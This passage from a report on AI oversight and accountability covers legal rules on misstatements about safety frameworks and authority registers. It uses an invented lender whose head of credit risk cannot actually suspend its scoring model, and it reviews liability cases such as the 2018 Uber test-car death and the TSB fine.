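SB 53, as California (2025) enacted it, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their own frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

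The exception applies only if the developer's statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a developer announces that its safety committee approved a model, when the committee's rules only allow it to advise. The executives may have sincerely believed this. But if nobody had looked at the rules or asked the committee's chair, a court could well find the statement unreasonable. The statute sets no standard for how much checking is enough, so a developer that regularly tests its record is in a much better position than one that trusts it.

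Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises, among other things, its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the developer has wrongly described who approves models, each report could therefore contain a new false statement. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare what the company published with what it knew.

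An omission is harder to challenge than a false statement because the prohibitions cover statements. A half-truth can mislead, for instance if a developer publishes a list of everyone who can stop a release but leaves out a chief executive who can overrule them. The omission in OpenAI's framework looks like a weak basis for a challenge because it understates the company's oversight.

Not For Private Gain criticizes the separate framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 as narrower than the Preparedness Framework. The SB 53 framework omits, for example, the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and the clause that makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI misdescribed that group's role, the rule about statements on "its frontier AI framework" might not apply, because the role appears only in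 the Preparedness Framework. The broader rule on managing catastrophic risk would probably still apply.

A British financial firm must give the regulator a revised statement of responsibilities when a senior manager's responsibilities change significantly. Moving the scoring tool from the head of retail lending to the chief operating officer could trigger this duty, even if nobody joins or leaves the bank. Knowingly or recklessly giving the regulator materially false information under such a duty is a crime. But a statement can describe a senior manager's responsibilities accurately even if that manager has no practical way to switch the tool off.

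The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), bill A3356, takes a stricter approach. It would require operators of high-risk systems, explicitly including credit-scoring systems, to hold a state licence. The state would keep records of licensees, including the names of a corporate licensee's officers and directors, and publish a directory of licence holders. The bill provides for civil and criminal penalties, and a knowing misstatement in a filing would apparently be a misdemeanour. The bill went to a committee in January 2025 and has not become law. It will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends at the end of December.

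The word "knowing" would limit its reach, because most wrong entries come from neglect. An officer who files an out-of-date list believing it is current doesn't know it is false. California's test is stricter here, because a careless statement can fail it. But criminal penalties for carelessness would give organisations a strong reason to record as little as possible, which would make the records even less useful.

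### A lender that could not switch off its model

In an invented example, a lender's register gives the head of credit risk sole authority to suspend its scoring model. That entry contains more than most laws require. But only the IT department can turn the model off, and it won't do so unless the chief of operations agrees, because his staff would have to process the applications by hand.

At nine one morning, an analyst finds that an update has made the model misread part-time income. The head of credit risk immediately orders the model suspended. She spends half an hour discovering that her account can't suspend it, and IT takes another hour to pick up her request. The operations chief is on a flight and can't be reached for another three and a half hours. IT switches the model off at two in the afternoon.

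At 300 decisions an hour, the five-hour delay adds 1,500 decisions. If 8% of these are wrongful refusals, the delay harms 120 people, or 24 for each hour of delay.

The register contained two errors, and correcting the more obvious one would have achieved less. If her switch had worked but she had still needed the operations chief's agreement, she would have saved an hour and a half and spared 36 people. If she had still needed IT but not his agreement, she would have saved three and a half hours and spared 84. A review of software permissions alone would have missed the larger problem, because the need for his agreement was an unwritten custom.

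The operations chief has an interest in the decision because a needless suspension could overwhelm his staff. The lender can protect that interest without letting him delay a stop. In the corrected entry, the head of credit risk can hold back automatic refusals and leave approvals running, which creates less manual work than a full shutdown. The operations chief hears about it immediately, and the model can't restart without his agreement.

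| Field | Old entry | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Credit model" | Personal-loan scoring model, all versions: holding automatic refusals or switching the model off; retraining and changes to the cut-off are separate decisions |
| Holder | Head of credit risk | Head of credit risk, by name, with the date she took the post |
| Level | Sole | Sole authority to suspend; shared with the operations chief to restart |
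| Deputy | None | Duty fraud manager, who may suspend if the holder has not answered within 10 minutes |
| System permissions | Blank | Holder and deputy can each suspend from their own accounts; if that fails, the IT engineer on call acts on either one's order without further agreement |
| People to notify | Blank | Operations chief, immediately |
| Review date | None | 1 March 2027, or earlier after a change of staff, model or permissions, or a failed drill |

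If the holder doesn't answer, the ten-minute wait adds 50 decisions and about four wrongful refusals. The lender could shorten the wait, but a deputy who acts too quickly may contradict an order the holder is about to give. The deputy comes from another department so that one reorganisation is less likely to remove both.

The lender should not enter any of this until IT has changed the permissions and the operations chief has accepted the new rule. Until then, the accurate entry is that the head of credit risk and the operations chief share authority to suspend, and that only IT can carry it out. The lender's lawyers may dislike this entry because it documents a weakness that the EU's AI Act arguably doesn't allow. But the head of credit risk can learn from it whom to call at nine in the morning, and it gives her colleagues a reason to fix the problem.

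### How to check a register

*Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template that would have helped the lender find the gap. Organisations fill it in separately for three layers of oversight: real-time control of outputs, longer-term correction of the system, and compliance. For each layer, they describe the overseers' authority and responsibilities, the escalation procedures, and any technical dependencies that limit what the overseers can do. If the lender had described the dependencies honestly, it would have seen that the head of credit risk relied on IT.

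However, the template has no separate field for sole, shared or veto authority, so somebody at the lender could write "can halt the model" under authority and repeat the mistake. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it clarified who was responsible for what and exposed dependencies that people might otherwise have overlooked. These exercises tested whether the template is workable and useful for thinking an arrangement through, but not whether organisations that complete it stop faulty systems sooner.

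A completed form can also show that a procedure exists without showing that anyone can carry it out. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. One of their sample checklist items is whether there is a stop button that lets the overseer intervene. The lender could tick that box because its model has an off switch. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while testers measured whether they spotted errors and intervened. This gives much better evidence, but a small firm may lack the expertise and money to do it, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another.

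Checking who can stop a system is easier than testing whether overseers understand it. The simplest check is to compare the register with the system's permissions. IT exports a list of every account that can suspend the model, and someone outside IT matches it against the names in the register. This shows which registered holders can't act and which people have power that the register omits, such as a contractor whose access nobody removed. Software can repeat the comparison every night. At the lender, it would have found the missing switch but not the operations chief, because it can't detect unwritten rules.

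Decision logs help a reviewer identify the unwritten rules. For each past override, suspension or release, the reviewer can compare the registered holder with the person who gave the order, the person who carried it out and anyone whose agreement they sought first. System logs alone may be misleading, since they would show that an IT engineer switched the model off but not who told him to, so the reviewer also needs the emails or support tickets. If the lender has suspended its model only twice in three years, the reviewer won't learn much about suspensions from the logs, though they may contain thousands of overrides.

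In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for this comparison. He describes each grant of authority by who may take what action on what object, in which circumstances and on whose say-so, and scores how far the documents differ from practice. He argues that the grant must hold consistently in five places: people's actual standing with one another, the organisation's vocabulary, its formal procedures, its software permissions and the outside world. At the lender, the sole power to suspend existed only in the formal procedures.

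Shariff would estimate the score from decision logs, from an analysis of whom people in the organisation actually turn to, and from structured interviews. He would accept a score only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it, because each group can detect failures that the others can't. He also proposes a separate audit of who sets an AI agent's objectives and permissions, since that person can gain power over decisions without appearing on any organisation chart.

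None of this has been validated, as Shariff says he has planned a pilot but not yet run one, so an organisation has no basis for treating any particular score as acceptable. The underlying comparisons are still worthwhile without a score. So is his warning that people have long used their judgement to make up for wrong records, and that AI agents may not. An experienced analyst at the lender might have known to call the operations chief before his flight. An agent instructed to alert the registered holder would have alerted her and done nothing more.

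Timed stop drills come closest to testing a real shutdown. The clock should run from the first alarm to the last automatic decision, because most of the lender's delay came before anyone touched the switch. Some drills should be unannounced and outside office hours, since the operations chief will be at his desk if everybody knows the date. In some, the holder should pretend to be unreachable. To avoid harming applicants, the lender can send refusals to human staff for a few minutes instead of shutting the model down, and test the full shutdown on a copy.

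A few successful drills are weak evidence that a procedure works, because one that fails one time in five would still pass four quarterly drills in a row 41% of the time. The lender learns more from the reasons for any delay than from the pass rate. A single drill in which IT asked for the operations chief's agreement would have exposed the unwritten rule.

Interviews can find the same problem without stopping anything. The interviewer should ask each holder what they can stop, whose agreement they need and who acts when they are away, and should see them separately so that they don't adjust their answers to match. If two people each name the other, the interviewer has found a problem that might otherwise come to light only in an emergency. It is just as important to interview the people who would carry out the order and ask whose instruction they would obey. At the lender, the head of credit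 risk would have said that she could suspend the model, and the IT engineer would have said that he needed the go-ahead from operations first.

Langer and colleagues leave open whether organisations should retest after every system update or change of staff, and they warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. For the register, a sensible start is to check it after any of these events: a holder's departure or long leave, a reorganisation, a new model version, a change of supplier or permissions, or an incident in which the wrong person was contacted. The human resources system can flag most staffing changes automatically, provided that it includes contractors. A yearly review should remain as a backstop, because customs like the one at the lender can develop without any of these events.

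## Who is held responsible when oversight fails?

When oversight of an AI system fails, the law mostly holds the organisation liable, and in some industries a regulator can also penalise the executive in charge. But the person closest to the system can suffer the worst personal consequences. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the woman behind the wheel but not the company, although investigators had found serious failings by both. It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to the power, knowledge and time each person had, which differ under sole, shared and veto authority.

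### The organisation, its executives and its overseers

Suppose the bank's scoring tool wrongly refuses 500 applicants before anyone stops it. A regulator could fine the bank, and the applicants could sue it. A financial regulator could also pursue the senior manager responsible for the tool. The bank could discipline the loan officer who kept accepting the refusals, and a newspaper could print her name. None of these consequences rules out the others.

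Fines under the EU's AI Act fall on the organisation. Under Article 99, a deployer that neglects its duties, including giving overseers enough authority, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The same maximum applies to providers. The Act itself sets no fine for the bank's executives or for the loan officer, who isn't a deployer because she uses the tool under the bank's authority.

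A fine doesn't compensate the applicants. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove compensation claims like theirs, but it dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned. National law therefore largely determines whether the bank was at fault, whether it is liable for its employee's mistakes and whether it can recover money from her. German courts, for example, generally don't make employees compensate their employer for slight negligence.

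A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it would do more for a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool than for an applicant refused a loan.

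### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also let a problem with a clogged pipe continue for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

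The rules for approving a technology can also shift blame onto its human operator. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The vendor of a scoring tool could do something similar by requiring officers, in its instructions, to check every refusal close to the cut-off. Any wrongful refusal in that range would then look like the officer's mistake, even if she had 20 seconds for each file.

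Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't tell from the machine that anything was wrong. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines immediately and she visibly did something wrong.

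The article covers public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. It draws on a few well-known accidents, so it can't establish how often operators are unfairly blamed.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone behind the wheel, assigned to watch the road and take over if the software failed, so she had sole authority to stop the system while it was running.

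The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier movements each time. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

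Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyers claimed she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber's staff (Fox News, 2023).

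Uber had removed or neglected most of the safeguards against an inattentive driver. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

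Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The company had reason to look, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It also had no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations did that job without experience in safety management.

Vasquez therefore only partly fits Elish's description. She had a working brake and a clear view of the road, and she chose to stream a show. But Uber had given her a task that the NTSB said humans are "very poor" at, and had taken away the colleague who might have kept her alert.

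The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, finds this division of blame surprising because the NTSB accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor reliable automation. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he called the actions of both the driver and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem".

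The legal outcomes for Uber and Vasquez differed more than the findings about them. An Arizona county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for her conduct, but it is harder to justify that nobody at Uber answered in court for the decisions that left her as the only safeguard.

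A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver's Tesla was using Autopilot and he was reaching for his phone when the car killed a young woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

AI agents are giving many more people a version of Vasquez's job. They often ask their users to approve actions, which makes the same person both user and overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that supervising humans can face liability claims, even though nobody can practically review the hundreds of successive decisions that a network of agents makes. An office worker who approves 400 actions a day, at ten seconds each, spends more than an hour on it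 without time to investigate any of them, so her approvals would be poor evidence that she had judged the actions to be safe.

### When nobody answers

A group decision can leave nobody answerable. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each official by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected always holding the person at the top responsible, and he also rejected holding the whole group responsible.

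Suppose a committee of five at the bank unanimously approves a faulty scoring model, though only a majority is required. Each member can truthfully say that her vote made no difference, since the model would have passed four to one without it. If the bank accepts that excuse from all five, it can't hold any of them responsible for the decision. If the rule requires unanimity, the excuse is false, because any member could have stopped the model, although she can still say that she relied on a colleague's expertise. This argument for shared authority doesn't depend on error rates.

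The same accident can create both a moral crumple zone, where the human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, and a problem of many hands, where so many people contributed that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Uber's choices about crew size, braking and camera checks probably involved many managers and engineers. No single choice made the crash inevitable, whereas Vasquez's distraction was recorded on video.

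### The TSB fine and "reasonable steps"

British financial regulation tries to prevent the problem of many hands by assigning responsibilities to senior managers in advance. A failure at TSB, a British bank, tested this approach. The case did not involve AI, but its central question was how far an executive may trust a supplier's assurances about technology.

In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company. Online, telephone and branch services failed for 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve the disruption fully. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England. Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle.

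The rule Abarca broke requires senior managers to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation, but it doesn't require them to succeed. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded in its *Final Notice* (2023) that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position, given how large and risky the project was.

The regulator objected mainly to how Abarca handled a letter from SABIS. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the assurances from SABIS's own suppliers contained caveats. The letter was not in the board's papers. Abarca wrote in a single paragraph of his report that TSB could rely on it, but he did not verify that SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. He had also not made sure that TSB formally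 reassessed SABIS after services that went live early ran into trouble.

The regulator did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the move in 2017. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income, before the discount. Delaying a project once therefore doesn't excuse a manager from checking the evidence the next time.

TSB had split responsibility for outsourcing between Abarca and another senior manager, with Abarca managing the relationship with SABIS. This division made it possible to identify which failures were his.

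A head of credit risk who approved a scoring tool based on a vendor's letter would make a similar mistake. She should ask which tests the vendor has finished, read the results and their caveats, and reassess the vendor if early versions go wrong. If she does all this and the tool still fails, the reasonable steps test ought to protect her.

The test leaves gaps. The regulator took five years to fine Abarca, and it fined him for his own assurances. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* raises the question of whether a senior manager might also be liable for misconduct by more junior staff. That matters for AI because the person who misses an error is often junior.

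There is also little guidance on what counts as reasonable for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of 2026, how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Judges have been more direct with lawyers. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a solicitor who had relied on his client's AI-assisted research without checking it, and the resulting court filings cited 18 cases that did not exist. The judges referred him to his regulator and said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must also take practical measures.

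### Does personal liability improve oversight?

Supporters of personal liability argue that a fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, and that the people who made the decision may have left. An executive who could lose 15% of a year's income has a reason to read the supplier's letter. A regulator also has someone to question, and can compare what that person did with what the job required. The flight simulator experiments give some support to the idea that accountability makes people more careful, since participants accountable for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But they had to justify themselves to researchers, and weren't facing a fine or a criminal record.

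Critics expect organisations to use the named person as a scapegoat. They also expect overseers to refuse good systems to protect themselves. Suppose that approving an unsafe scoring model is 23 times as bad for the bank as blocking a safe one. The bank should then block any version with more than a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of being unsafe. If personal liability makes a bad approval ten times worse for the compliance officer, but a needless refusal no worse, she will block any version with more than about a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. She would therefore block a version with a 2% chance of being unsafe, even though the bank should use it.

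This assumes that her incentives already matched the bank's. Often they don't, because colleagues complain about every delay while nobody traces a bad approval back to her. Some personal liability would then correct her bias towards approval, and only greater liability would make her too cautious. The dispute is partly about whether overseers today are too willing to approve or too cautious, which probably varies between organisations.

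The third worry is that competent people will decline the job. Macfarlanes reports that the Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, so the risk is real. Banks can pay executives extra for taking that risk, but a loan officer on an ordinary salary doesn't get that extra pay and has less control over her workload and tools.

There is good reason to treat executives and front-line overseers differently. After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away, and hired experienced safety managers. Vasquez, the operator in the crash, could have put her phone down, but she couldn't have made any of these changes. Personal liability is most useful when it falls on people who control the staffing, equipment and information that oversight depends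 on.

### Can a promised penalty be too large?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* derives a ceiling on penalties in contracts, not on fines for overseers. Clients often can't tell whether capable people are behind an AI service. A provider could reassure them by promising to pay a multiple of their losses if the service fails, since that promise would be expensive for a provider without real human backup. But English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, so the paper models how large a multiple they would enforce.

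Compensation for each proven failure has to be greater than the client's loss because clients can't prove every failure. Suppose a client could prove 85% of failures, but an AI checker built on the same model as the service makes the same mistakes and reduces that figure by 40%. The client can then prove only 51% of failures (0.85 × 0.6), and needs about 1.96 times its loss for each proven failure to recover its losses on average.

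The model makes two main assumptions about courts. If a court recognises a legitimate interest in keeping capable humans behind the AI, it enforces the largest multiple the law allows, and otherwise it awards only the actual loss. It recognises that interest only where the multiple that people expect courts to enforce would be enough to distinguish reliable providers from unreliable ones. This makes the law partly self-fulfilling. If *m* is the expected multiple, *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which it is high enough, and λ the most that courts would add to the actual loss, the next expected multiple is

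*m*′ = 1 + λ*F*(*m*).

With the paper's figures for England (λ = 3), the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce settles at either 1 or 4. If it starts below 1.77, it falls to 1, and clients can no longer learn anything about human oversight from a promise to pay. If it starts above 1.77, it rises to 4. If insurers withdraw and providers can't cover 1.77 times the loss for long enough, the multiple falls to 1 and generally stays there even after the insurers return.

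These results are conditional. According to the paper, no court is known to have recognised such an interest, and the paper's figures are calibrated from legal sources and an earlier model, not estimated from data. Providers may also be able to avoid the ceiling by drafting the payment as a price adjustment instead of a penalty.

A regulator therefore can't use the model to decide how much to fine an overseer. Its point about ability to pay still applies, because raising a fine beyond what someone can pay adds little deterrence and no compensation. If a faulty tool causes £10 million of losses, suing the loan officer would ruin her and leave nearly all of the losses uncovered, so personal liability can only supplement the bank's liability.

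### Dividing responsibility under each kind of authority

No general law allocates blame according to whether authority was sole, shared or a veto. A reasonable starting point is to hold people responsible for what they had the power to change, could have known and had time to consider, and to hold the organisation responsible for giving them that power, knowledge and time. The table applies this to the bank's decision to introduce a faulty scoring model.

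| The compliance officer's position | What she should answer for | What could excuse her | What others should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | The whole decision | Somebody hid the fault, or she had no realistic chance to find it | Giving her the staff, time and information to decide |
| Shared authority | The whole decision, together with her co-signatory | She made proper checks and her co-signatory withheld a warning | Her co-signatory answers for his own checks |
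| Veto authority | Failing to object to a fault she knew of or should have found | She didn't receive the complete file in time, or the decision was outside her veto | The head of lending answers for the decision itself |
| Advisory role | The honesty and quality of her advice | She gave a clear warning | Whoever ignored the warning answers for that |

When one person has sole authority, it is easy to trace responsibility to them, but also easy to blame them for decisions they didn't make. Vasquez alone could stop the car, but she didn't decide how many operators were in it or whether Volvo's automatic emergency braking was on, so she shouldn't be held responsible for those decisions.

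Under shared authority, each person should answer for the whole decision, as in the British regime, but an investigator should still examine each person's conduct separately. For example, one person may have asked for the test results and received a false summary that the other wrote.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a veto holder did nothing. Suppose the compliance officer received the complete file on Monday, had five working days to object, and never opened it. She let the faulty model through by not objecting, and she should be held responsible much as if she had signed the approval carelessly. If the head of lending didn't send the file until Friday afternoon, or left out the failed tests, most of the responsibility shifts to him.

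Holding her responsible for every file she didn't veto would backfire, because she would veto anything she hadn't had time to read or insist on a joint sign-off instead. If the bank wants to keep a true veto, it should hold her responsible only for files that reached her complete and on time.

Anyone who overrules an overseer's veto should take responsibility for the risk the overseer identified, as NASA's administrator did when he approved Discovery's launch in 2006. Similarly, an overseer who lacks the power or time to do the job should be able to say so in writing and decline it, and a manager who appoints her anyway should answer for any harm she can't prevent as a result.
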